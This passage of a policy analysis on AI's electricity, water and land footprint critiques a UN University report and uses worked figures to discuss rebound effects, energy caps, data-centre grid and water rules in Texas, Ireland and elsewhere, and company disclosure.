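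Their scenario for web search would add 15 TWh only if every search used 3 Wh. At 0.3 Wh, the top of the range they cite for recent language models, it would add 1.5 TWh. Other chatbots also use energy, but even ten times ChatGPT's traffic would use less than 4 TWh.

Several other uses must account for part of the gap:

- **Reasoning:** If a tenth of ChatGPT's prompts needed long reasoning, all its prompts together would use about 1.6 TWh a year, on the figures of Oviedo and colleagues.
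- **Training and experiments:** Ten models that each took 100 GWh to train, with three times as much spent on experiments, would use 4 TWh.
- **Agents:** At 150 Wh a task, people would have to run about 180 million tasks a day to use 10 TWh a year. That is hard to believe for 2025, but easier to imagine by 2030.
- **AI that users don't notice:** Social networks, shops and advertisers use AI to rank posts, recommend products and choose advertisements. Companies don't publish how much electricity this takes.
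- **Spare capacity:** Servers draw power while they wait for work, and most estimates for single tasks leave this out.

The 93 TWh estimate could also be too high, since it depends on assumptions about how many AI servers are running and how heavily they are used. An overestimate is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the IEA's figures imply an even higher total. The more likely explanation is that much of AI's electricity goes to development and to commercial uses that the public never sees, and that chatbot questions are only a small part of AI's footprint.

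### What users can change

The estimate that a "concise mode" for ChatGPT would save 87 to 98 GWh a year assumes that 30% fewer tokens would cut energy use per prompt by 25%. Aczel and colleagues call this an illustrative scenario, but some news coverage presented it as a finding.

The assumption is reasonable for the hardware, since Oviedo and colleagues find that energy use rises roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. How people would react to shorter answers is less certain. A concise answer would use 0.315 Wh instead of 0.42 Wh, so the saving would disappear if one in three led to a follow-up question that was also answered concisely.

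Leaving out "please", as Madani suggested, saves almost no energy. At Couch's rate, one extra input token uses about 0.0004 Wh, a thousandth of what a typical prompt uses. Dropping one such word from every ChatGPT prompt for a year would save about 0.4 GWh. A separate "thank you" message uses much more energy than an added "please" because the model has to write a reply.

Users can save more energy by avoiding heavy tasks they don't need than by shortening chat answers. Not generating one 415 Wh video saves as much as shortening about 4,000 answers. Hausfather estimates that a small model uses a seventh to a fifth as much energy per token as a leading one, and he now sends simple searches to small models.

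Using an agent only when the job needs one can also save energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups on software tasks and several kinds of hardware. Using no agent took the least energy in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and hardware, and using several agents together never took the least. But the multi-agent set-up was the most accurate at finding security flaws, where a missed flaw could cost far more than the electricity.

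None of this makes much difference to most people's own footprints. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Hausfather wrote in The Climate Brink that restraint by heavy users "is not going to bend any curves". Even his agents would cause only about 370 kg of CO2e a year, roughly 2% of an average American's emissions.

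Companies can do more by changing their products' defaults. A video service can start at a lower resolution, and a chatbot can send easy questions to a small model. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an option to switch off reasoning can cut a query's energy use to a fifth or less. One such change reaches millions of people who would never read advice about prompts, which supports Gröger's complaint that the report should have focused on companies.

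### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use only if people don't respond by using AI much more. When a task becomes cheaper, people usually do it more often, and this rebound effect offsets some of the saving. If the extra use takes more energy than the efficiency gain saved, total energy use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

Whether greater efficiency reduces total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Suppose new software halves both the energy and the price of an AI task. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would run about 1.4 times as many tasks, and total energy use would fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, they would run twice as many and use the same energy. With 1.2, they would run 2.3 times as many and use 15% more.

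Estimates for cloud computing lie on both sides of that threshold. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and one of about 0.5 from a more recent study. It found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of AI's computing.

Electricity costs AI companies much less than chips do, so a better cooling system barely changes the price of an answer and should cause little rebound. Software that gets twice as many answers from the same chip lowers both costs per answer, so companies can cut prices further.

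Energy per task has fallen quickly. Google reported a 33-fold drop for its median Gemini text prompt in the year to May 2025, and Nvidia's newest chips use about a quarter as much energy per calculation as those from 2022. But use has also grown. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Gartner's forecast, which Bahi cites, implies that AI servers will use about 175 TWh in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

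These figures show that efficiency hasn't kept up with demand, but they don't show that efficiency caused the demand. AI also became more capable, companies built it into more products, and investors paid for free access. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to isolate the effect of price, for example by comparing customers of the same model whose price fell with similar customers whose price didn't.

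The evidence so far is more indirect. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Meta's account of its own operations, in which efficiency gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases" and electricity demand kept rising. That supports a rebound, but it is one company's explanation from 2022. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds in a simulation that halving the price of AI more than doubles its use, but this result depends on the model's assumptions about demand.

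*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an earlier period in which data centres' workload rose by 340% but their energy use by only 20 to 70%. Oviedo and colleagues also recall a 1999 forecast that the internet could take half of the US electricity supply by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. They expect AI to follow the same pattern. They cite an updated estimate of 600 to 800 TWh for all data centres in 2030, but the IEA's base case is 945 TWh and Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh.

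Aczel and colleagues write that greater efficiency is "normally associated with an increase in overall consumption". That is too strong as a general rule, since economists still dispute how often efficiency raises total use. With AI, increased use will probably cancel much of the saving from efficiency, but nobody has measured this rebound well enough to say whether it exceeds the saving.

The move from chatbots to agents may matter more than the energy used by any one task. By Bahi's figures, someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day uses about 7 Wh. Adding one agent task raises this to 157 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues think foreseeable improvements could cut the energy of a query by a factor of 8 to 20. If agents benefited equally, the person's daily use would fall to 8–20 Wh, still more than the original 7 Wh.

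Across a billion people, such changes would affect the whole power system. Bahi calculates that if each person used five short chat answers a day, the total would be 0.6 TWh a year. If each used twenty answers and ten coding-agent tasks a day, it would be 550 TWh, nearly as much as all data centres are likely to use in 2026. He offers this to illustrate scale, and most people have no reason to run ten coding tasks a day.

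### Whether caps would work

To limit the rebound, Aczel and colleagues recommend resource budgets, such as caps on tokens, GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour) or kilowatt-hours. If an organisation has a fixed budget of kilowatt-hours, more efficient AI lets it do more work but can't increase its electricity use.

One objection to a cap is that it also stops useful work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) discusses a similar objection to taxing AI by the token, which is that higher prices would slow adoption and delay its benefits. It suggests that governments could wait to apply the tax until AI brings transformative economic growth. That answer doesn't suit an environmental cap, which would have to take effect while use is still growing.

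How much useful work a cap would stop depends partly on the unit used to set it. A token cap is a poor choice because, by Couch's estimates, an output token uses 50 times as much energy as a cached one, and a token from a large model uses more than one from a small model. Staff could stay within the cap and still use more electricity.

A cap on kilowatt-hours lets people choose the work they value most. With 1,000 kWh a month, a company could run about 2.4 million chat prompts, 6,700 agent tasks or 2,400 demanding videos. But a company that rents AI over the internet can't manage such a budget unless the provider reports how much energy the company's use consumes.

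Limits on single tasks are harder to justify. Jegham and colleagues suggest that governments encourage a maximum footprint for each request. Such a limit could block one long calculation that helps a doctor choose a treatment, while allowing a billion trivial requests that each stay under it.

Limits on single tasks are also hard to set for agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents can only roughly predict their token use before they start. If a cap stops a task halfway, the energy already used is wasted. A monthly budget for a whole department avoids much of this problem, because tasks that use less than expected can offset one that uses more.

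Organisations can also reduce waste before they give up anything useful. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues for dividing energy use by the number of successful tasks. One small model in its tests finished every task but got only 76% right, so its energy per correct result was about a third higher than its energy per finished task. A manager who compared models only by energy per request might choose one that uses little energy per run but that staff have to run several times.

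Stopping attempts that seem likely to fail would also save energy. In the AgentStop experiments, nearly 60% of the energy for coding tasks went into the first ten steps, so a system would have to recognise failure quickly to save much. It would also sometimes stop a task that was about to succeed.

Even well-designed budgets would do little to reduce the world total if only some organisations adopted them. As long as AI companies are short of chips, when one customer uses less computing, they can sell the freed capacity to another. A budget would then reduce that customer's footprint without reducing the data centre's electricity use. Voluntary budgets would have more effect if enough customers adopted them to make companies build fewer data centres.

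A government could cap the whole industry's electricity use, but it would then have to decide who gets the electricity. If it auctioned the allowance, an advertising company might outbid a hospital. If officials divided it by purpose, they would have to judge the value of uses they know little about. An organisation has a better idea of what its own AI work is worth, so the case for kilowatt-hour budgets is stronger for an organisation than for a whole country.

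## Bringing data centres into energy, water and land planning

Governments can decide where data centres may be built, when they may connect to the grid and how much water they may take, all without rationing AI. Aczel and colleagues want governments to use these ordinary powers by including AI infrastructure in energy system planning, carbon accounting, water governance and land-use permitting. They recommend including projected AI demand in energy and climate plans, using siting guidelines and incentives to steer data centres away from water-stressed or high-carbon regions, and rewarding low footprints in public procurement. They also want local communities to have an early say in siting decisions and a share of the benefits.

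Aczel and colleagues assign the assessment of cumulative impacts to data centre operators and utilities. But an operator rarely knows what its competitors plan for the same river or substation, so a planning authority would also have to do much of this work.

These requests rest on six principles for a "responsible AI ecosystem": transparency, sustainable use, global cooperation, efficient design, equity for the communities that bear the burdens, and responsibility for hardware from mining to disposal. The principles are so general that hardly anyone would object to them. A data centre with the newest chips and its own gas turbines could do well on efficiency and badly on equity, and Aczel and colleagues don't explain which should count for more. They also don't set a threshold that an inspector could use to find anyone in breach. Since 2025, several governments have written rules that are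 specific enough to enforce.

### Forecasts and speculative requests

Energy planning for AI needs a demand forecast, and grid connection requests are a poor basis for one. Utilities complain that developers submit the same project in several places and wait to see who approves it first, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. A 2023 law made the problem worse in Texas by requiring ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to count every prospective large user without fully vetting the projects. By late 2025 the requests totalled more than 200 gigawatts, well over twice the Texas grid's record demand.

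A planner can discount the requests:

*expected demand = requests × share that aren't duplicates × share that developers build × share of the requested power they use*

A utility might receive data centre requests for 10,000 megawatts (MW), half of which are duplicates. If developers build 40% of the rest and those data centres draw 70% of the power they requested, the expected demand is 1,400 MW. If developers build 60%, it is 2,100 MW. Other customers pay for power lines nobody needs if the utility overestimates demand, and the grid runs short of power if it underestimates.

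Regulators can improve these guesses by making requests expensive. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, requires a large user to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that might replace the project. In March 2026 the state's utility commission published a draft rule for new users of 75 MW or more, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The draft added a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and made users pay all the direct costs of their connection (Mondaq, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*). The fee for a 100 MW data centre would be $5 million, which is small compared with the cost of the building and its chips, but a developer who took the same project far enough to owe the fee at ten sites would pay $50 million.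 In June the commission also approved a new ERCOT process for evaluating such requests (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026).

In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 MW that connect to AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and other parts of the state. For up to 12 years, including a period in which they build up their demand, these data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop suggests that many developers had not been sure they would build, though some may have taken serious projects to another state. Virginia's regulator approved similar terms, starting in 2027, for customers of Dominion, the state's largest utility.

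Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, expects data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of the country's electricity, up from 9.4 TWh in 2025. This forecast includes only demand that EirGrid has already contracted to supply, so it leaves out speculative projects but also serious ones that haven't signed yet. A parliamentary committee heard a projection of about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

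### Ireland's conditions for joining the grid

Ireland has gone furthest in attaching energy conditions to grid connections. In December 2025, its Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) published a policy that ended a de facto moratorium on new connections. The CRU requires a new data centre to provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, with enough capacity to match the maximum power it can draw from the grid. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market so that other customers can also use its power.

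A new data centre must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity from the Republic of Ireland. Projects that have had state support contracts don't count. The developer has six years to reach 80% and must show the grid operators a credible plan. The renewable requirement applies to sites as small as 1 MVA (roughly one megawatt), according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The operators must also consider whether the grid is constrained at the exact location; previously they looked at a whole region.

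A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh. To match 80% of that, its developer would need about 700 GWh of new renewable electricity a year, or roughly 270 to 290 MW of onshore wind turbines at typical Irish output. Until the turbines are running, gas plants might supply most of the extra electricity. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit up to 350,000 tonnes a year, or 2.1 million over six years. Once the developer reaches 80%, the remaining 175 GWh would account for about 70,000 tonnes a year. The 80% is an annual total, though, and gas plants would still have to run on calm nights.

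In The Irish Times (2026), Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, called the 80% target a step change but conceded that the six years could involve significant use of fossil fuels. Three environmental groups argue in ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that the policy would lock Ireland into expensive, high-emitting gas for years, breaching Irish climate law and the EU's energy efficiency directive.

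The High Court began hearing the case in November 2026, and the CRU denied any breach. Its lawyers argued that its primary role is to protect the security of the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres* reports that the regulator had earlier considered that the climate act doesn't give it the function of setting connection policy on any basis other than its existing duties. The dispute matters for the UNU-INWEH recommendations because "integrating" climate goals into energy planning achieves little if the body that approves connections has no legal duty to apply them.

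Texas also attaches conditions to connections, but to keep the grid reliable. Large users that connect after 2025 can lose power when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut demand in an emergency, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. ERCOT can also tell some of them to switch to their backup generators. These rules protect homes from blackouts, but many backup generators burn diesel, so the air nearby may get dirtier.

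### Adding up the projects

An official who assesses data centres one at a time may find each one manageable, even if ten together would overload the grid or drain an aquifer. A cumulative assessment adds the new project's demand to that of everything already operating, approved or likely, and compares the total with what the grid, pipeline or river can supply in a bad year.

Ireland's regulator, the CRU, did a calculation of this kind for gas in 2026. It found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large gas-fired power stations or 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. Data centres are to get cheaper gas in exchange for accepting possible interruptions.

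The connection policy by itself could have made the problem worse. Developers who have to match their demand with their own generators will often choose gas, which shifts pressure from the electricity grid to the gas network. Officials would have missed this shift if they had assessed only electricity.

### Water permits

To set permits by river basin or aquifer, the authority starts with the water available in a dry year, subtracts what ecosystems and existing users need, and lets new users apply for the rest. Suppose an aquifer can safely supply 20 billion litres a year and existing permits cover 19 billion. A 100 MW data centre would need between 0.4 and 1.6 billion litres a year for cooling, at the rates of 0.5 to 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour given earlier. The remaining 1 billion litres would be enough only if its cooling system were efficient.

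In 2024, an environmental court in Santiago, Chile, partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google later said it would restart the application with air cooling. The court's order covered the aquifer's future state as well as the volume Google wanted, which is the main advantage of assessing the whole source.

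In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The council then adopted a rule that any customer planning to use more than 7.4 million gallons (28 million litres) a month needs a conservation plan and the council's approval. The 100 MW data centre above would exceed that limit at either cooling rate. Project Blue's developer kept its site in the surrounding county and switched to a design that needs much less water but more electricity. The city protected its water supply but could not decide whether the data centre was built or where its electricity came from.

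Neither approach covers the water that evaporates from distant reservoirs and power stations, which is the only water included in the UNU-INWEH footprint. Tucson, for example, can't regulate a dam in another state. Only energy planners can reduce this evaporation, by choosing electricity sources that need less water.

### Zoning and choosing sites

Zoning rules determine which land a developer can use and whether the public gets a hearing. Until March 2025, developers in parts of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 200 data centres, could build them "by right", without a vote by elected officials. New proposals now need a special exception, which requires public hearings and a vote by the county's board of supervisors. This gives residents the early say that Aczel and colleagues recommend, but the change came too late for them to influence most of the data centres near their homes.

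Zoning can also attract projects to suitable places. The CRU wants the Irish state to lead the sector's development with spatial planning and targets, and a government plan has since proposed sites where heavy industry can locate beside renewable power. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported that the grid is under pressure in Dublin, Cork, Galway, Limerick and Waterford, so Ireland needs such sites.

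Singapore decides how much data-centre capacity to allow and then makes companies compete for it. In December 2025 it invited bids for at least 200 MW of new data centres. Bidders had to plan for at least half of their energy to come from approved green sources, and had to keep overhead, the extra electricity for cooling and other losses, to 25%. Running at full power, 200 MW of data centres would use about 1.75 TWh a year. This is the only example here in which a government sets the total in advance. It works partly because Singapore is small, rich and attractive enough for companies to accept its terms.

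### Labels and public purchasing

The European Union has started with a rating scheme for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which the European Commission adopted on 21 September 2026. The scheme covers energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, clean power generated on site and the ability to cut demand when the grid is strained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Ratings run from A to G, like those on fridges. The European Parliament and member states had two months to examine the rules, and operators should display the first labels in 2027.

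Minimum standards could stop anyone from building a G-rated data centre, which a label doesn't do. The Commission plans to propose such standards in the second quarter of 2027, after a consultation that closes on 14 December 2026. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) mentions a 24-month supporting study that began in early 2026, so the proposal is due well before the study ends. The EU also aims to triple its data centre capacity, which could easily outweigh any savings from better designs.

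The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the EU's data centre ratings in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography does matter, since cooling a data centre in Seville takes more energy than cooling one in Helsinki. The Commission partly allows for this by aiming to make data centres comparable within the same region. But Aczel and colleagues want to steer projects from one region to another, and ratings designed for comparison within a region will do little to achieve that.

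In *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, Mereu (2026) criticises how the EU scheme treats renewable power. A green certificate proves that a renewable plant generated a unit of electricity, but a company can buy one from an old dam without adding any supply. Ireland's rule is stricter here because developers can't count projects that the state has already supported.

Public buyers could give the labels more influence by scoring bids on energy use as well as price. An agency buying computing services could, for example, award up to 70 points for price and 30 for energy use, with full points for the lowest bid on each and proportionally fewer for the others. Suppose one company offers the service for €10 million with 2 GWh of electricity, and another for €10.5 million with 1.2 GWh. The cheaper offer gets 70 + 18 = 88 points, and the more efficient one wins with about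 67 + 30 = 97. The agency pays 5% more for a service that uses 40% less electricity. The same scoring would work for carbon, water or land if bidders had to supply comparable figures.

The EU has had green purchasing criteria for data centres and cloud services since 2020, but they are voluntary. The closest recent example in the United States used public land instead of purchasing. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites to AI data centre developers who would bring enough new clean power to match their needs. These conditions depended on an executive order, which President Trump revoked that July, before it had produced much of a result.

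### One data centre, two possible sites

The footprint factors in the UNU-INWEH report look like the ideal tool for choosing a site. Suppose a company can put its 100 MW data centre in Brazil or Hong Kong. At the world-average factors, 876 GWh has a footprint of about 368,000 tonnes of CO2e, 8.6 billion litres of water and 13.6 square kilometres of land. Adjusting these by the differences that Aczel and colleagues give for each place produces the following:

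| 876 GWh a year | Brazil | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 85,000 tonnes | 526,000 tonnes |
| Water | 25 billion litres | 2.9–4.9 billion litres |
| Land | about 40 km² | a fraction of 13.6 km² |

Brazil is far better than Hong Kong for carbon but far worse for water and land. Choosing Brazil would avoid about 441,000 tonnes of emissions and would use 20 to 22 billion more litres of water and at least 26 square kilometres more land. That is roughly 46,000 to 50,000 extra litres of water for each tonne avoided.

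Ranking the two sites requires deciding how much water a tonne of CO2e is worth. If a planner values a tonne of CO2e at $100 and ignores land, Brazil is the better choice as long as a cubic metre of water is worth less than about $2. At $20 a tonne, the threshold drops to about 40 cents. Putting any price on land lowers it further. A site with lower carbon, water and land footprints would be the better choice however a planner weighted them, but the low-carbon grids that rely on dams don't offer such a site.

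Aczel and colleagues provide no weights. They write that reducing one footprint "must not simply transfer the burden elsewhere", which, taken literally, would rule out a move in either direction. Leaving the weights out is defensible, because the value of water in a Brazilian river basin is a political question that researchers in Canada shouldn't settle. But they could have shown planners how to settle it, for example with a calculation like this one.

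Their advice to avoid high-carbon and water-stressed regions doesn't settle the choice either. It counts against Hong Kong, but it may not rule out Brazil, because a region can have a large water footprint without being water-stressed, and parts of Brazil have plenty of water. The planner would need to know which dams supply the site and how scarce water is downstream.

The water figure is also uncertain because it depends on how hydropower's footprint is calculated. Allowing for reservoirs' other uses and for the water the land lost before flooding could cut that footprint to about a fifth, as in the example in the section on water. Brazil's total would then be about 6 billion litres, only 1 to 3 billion more than Hong Kong's. The factors are also averages, so they don't show which power stations would meet the new demand. A planner should use the table to decide what to ask the local grid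 operator and water authority.

### Objections to stricter planning

Companies warn that slow planning drives investment away. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (October 2026) reflects this concern in Ireland, where delays in getting grid connections deter developers. Court cases add to the wait. Ireland's planning authority approved a €1.6 billion data centre near Ennis in 2024. Opponents lost in the High Court, but the Supreme Court did not refuse to hear an appeal until October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). Zara West of the law firm Pinsent Masons said the challenge to the connection policy is likely to affect other projects by increasing regulatory uncertainty.

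Developers can avoid one government's restrictions by building elsewhere. Singapore's earlier halt on new data centres sent many to Johor, and Project Blue stayed just outside Tucson's control. If a project moves to a place with a coal-heavy grid and weak water rules, the environment may be worse off than if the first government had approved it.

Strict rules don't have to be slow. A developer that knows it must get 80% of its power from new renewable sources can work out the cost before buying land, which is harder when officials decide case by case. *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*, by O'Neill and Loughrey, describes the Irish policy as a structured replacement for a reactive, moratorium-style approach. Places that receive displaced projects can also tighten their own rules. In November 2025 a Johor official said the state had stopped approving the designs that used the most water. Neighbouring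 governments would save themselves trouble by agreeing on minimum conditions first, and the vague principle of global cooperation could have some practical use here.

Another objection is that strict siting rules would deny investment to poorer regions. A rule against building data centres on high-carbon grids, for example, would exclude India and Indonesia, even though Aczel and colleagues worry that too few countries have their own computing capacity.

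Setting conditions for new data centres would be fairer than excluding them. On India's average grid, the 100 MW data centre would have a carbon footprint of about 556,000 tonnes a year. If its developer had to supply 80% of the electricity from new solar farms, the footprint would fall to about 145,000 tonnes, including emissions from making the panels. That is roughly half the same data centre's footprint on the average American grid. However, borrowing to build solar farms usually costs more in poorer countries. Development banks could lower that cost, and rich countries that want cleaner data centres abroad could help pay.

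The hardest objection to answer is that the proposals contain no targets, deadlines or enforcement. A report written for every country can't specify how many megawatts Dublin should accept, and Stanciuc fairly credits it with providing a framework and figures that others can build on. But general principles often achieve little. New Zealand's AI framework draws on international principles that include sustainable development, yet Turnbull-McRae notes that no regulator there compiles data on AI's energy use or emissions.

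Aczel and colleagues could have recommended that governments set a minimum share of new clean power, a deadline for reaching it and a penalty for missing it, with each country setting the numbers. Ireland has the first two, but the CRU's announcement names no penalty for a developer that falls short after six years. By then customers will depend on the data centre, so disconnecting it would be difficult. A bond that the developer pays before connecting and gets back as its wind farms start generating would be easier to enforce.

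## What AI companies should disclose

Many disputes over the UN University report arise from missing company data. Outsiders can only estimate what share of data centre electricity goes to AI, how much of that goes to training, and how much energy generating a video with a commercial AI model takes. Aczel and colleagues want governments to make companies publish such figures routinely.

Aczel and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose standardised figures for energy, carbon, water and land. Each company would report training, deployment and inference separately, with inference broken down by task. It would also calculate its footprints twice, once using local grid factors and once using world averages. Outsiders should be able to verify the results and compare them across models and regions. They also suggest public dashboards, to discourage companies from publishing only favourable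 numbers.

### What readers could calculate

Suppose a company reports that its AI used 1,000 GWh in a year, 300 GWh for training and 700 GWh for deployment. Aczel and colleagues don't define deployment, but it could reasonably mean everything needed to run finished models, including idle servers and cooling. The company also reports its main tasks:

| Task | Energy per task | Tasks in the year | Total |
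|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | 0.3 Wh | 500 billion | 150 GWh |
| Image | 2 Wh | 20 billion | 40 GWh |
| Agent task | 100 Wh | 4 billion | 400 GWh |

The split between training and deployment shows that inference uses at most 70% of this company's AI energy, below the 80 to 90% that the report gives for AI as a whole. The breakdown by task shows that shorter chat answers would save little, because agents use 57% of the deployment energy while doing less than 1% of the tasks. The three tasks add up to 590 GWh, which leaves 110 GWh for idle servers and unlisted uses. If the company published only its 0.3 Wh per answer, the figure would be accurate, but nobody could estimate the company's total energy use from it.

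These calculations need the number of tasks, which Aczel and colleagues don't explicitly ask companies to publish. The omission is odd because their own formula multiplies the energy per query by the number of queries.

Reporting each footprint with both local and world-average factors would separate how much electricity a company uses from where it uses it. Take two companies that do the same amount of work:

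| Carbon footprint | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| With local grid factors | 60,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| With the world-average factor | 42,000 tonnes | 84,000 tonnes |

Dividing the second row by the world average of 0.42 kg per kilowatt-hour gives 100 GWh for A and 200 GWh for B. B's local footprint is half of A's only because its grid is four times cleaner. A reader who saw only the local figures would miss that B's computing is half as efficient. If companies published their electricity use, anyone could calculate the world-average figure, so the local factors would be the more valuable disclosure.

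Companies should also disclose how much water each data centre uses to cool its servers, because people who share a reservoir or an aquifer with it need that figure. Aczel and colleagues want companies to report energy use and the resulting footprints, which doesn't clearly include cooling water.

### The Secretary-General's request

Twenty days after the report appeared, the UN Secretary-General proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which UNU-INWEH says its report inspired. In *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*, Guterres (2026) called on every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems. He also asked them to commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. He supported the request by citing the report's comparison of data centres' water footprint with the basic needs of Sub-Saharan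 Africa.

Aczel and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory, but the initiative is voluntary. The UN announced it without asking the industry for input, according to a UN official cited in *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (Schonhardt, 2026). In his speech, Guterres did not say how to calculate the footprints, when the first disclosures are due or which organisation would collect them. His 2030 date applies only to the request for renewable power, which is much harder to meet than the request for disclosure. Renewables supply about 27% of the electricity that data centres use and coal about 30%, according to IEA figures cited in *‘It is time to come clean’* (St. John, 2026).

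Guterres repeated the call in July. As of early December 2026, no major AI company appears to have publicly joined the initiative, and the UN does not appear to have issued a reporting method, a deadline or any company data under it. Guterres's term ends this month, so the initiative's future depends partly on whether his successor takes it up.

In a separate effort, Türkiye and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the Antalya AI Pledge at the COP31 climate talks, which Türkiye hosted in November. Signatories agree to support the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts, among other aims. In an annex to COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, governments can also tick an option to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data. The text describes all of these aims as voluntary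 and rules out new obligations.

Unlike Guterres's initiative, the pledge comes with a method and a timetable. The ITU offers signatories the guidelines it published earlier in the year for measuring AI's environmental footprint, and plans to review progress at each annual climate conference until 2030 (ITU, 2026).

Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the COP31 AI pledge at its launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The pledge had 90 endorsements, from nine countries and a mix of companies, think tanks and campaign groups. South Korea was the only large country among them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Türkiye's industry minister gave a lower count of 80 endorsements, with 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı,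 271 somut taahhüt* (2026).

Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Amazon could meet this target while its total emissions from electricity rose, if it used more than about 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is likely, because Amazon doesn't publish its electricity use.

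In the World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky, the research organisation's chief data and AI officer, said the pledge set the right direction but had no means of holding countries and companies to it. He wants governments to require full disclosure, including of energy and water use. Experience with a similar voluntary group, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, supports him. It started in February 2025 with more than 90 members, including 37 companies, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, but more than a year later Guterres was still asking for basic figures.

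### What companies publish now

Large technology companies already publish yearly sustainability reports, but they differ in what they include. The latest reports from Google, Amazon and Microsoft show rising emissions and water use, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Alex de Vries-Gao, whose estimate of AI's water footprint appears in the section on water, ranked the companies for Axios on transparency alone. He put Meta first, Google and Microsoft roughly level behind it, and Amazon last.

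Amazon reports the best water efficiency of the four companies but provides the fewest figures. Google doesn't publish a companywide figure for water efficiency, and de Vries-Gao estimates from its other data that it would rank last. Microsoft has started to publish water and power figures for individual data centre locations, which de Vries-Gao called "a significant improvement in transparency".

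Only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated from its 2025 disclosures that this was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. The factors in the section on water imply a ratio of roughly 5 to 20 for data centres generally, so Meta's figure is slightly above that range. De Vries-Gao cautioned that nobody knows whether Meta is typical, because its competitors don't publish comparable numbers.

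These are mostly figures for whole companies or sites. They don't separate AI from other computing, so they can't be used to work out the split between training and inference that Aczel and colleagues want. They are also incomplete for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run much of their AI on other companies' servers. The electricity for a ChatGPT answer may be counted in Microsoft's total without being attributed to OpenAI.

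Some information about individual models comes from model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model's training, abilities and limits. Meta's card for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, reports 7.38 million hours of training on chips rated at 700 watts, and 1,999 tonnes of CO2e. That is enough for a rough check:

*7.38 million hours × 0.7 kW = 5.2 million kWh, or 5.2 GWh*

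*1,999 tonnes ÷ 5.2 GWh = about 0.39 kg per kWh*

The result is close to the average for American electricity, about 0.34 kg, so the emissions figure is plausible. But readers don't learn how much energy went into cooling, failed experiments or running the models after release. The documents that accompany leading closed models typically cover safety tests in detail but give no energy figure.

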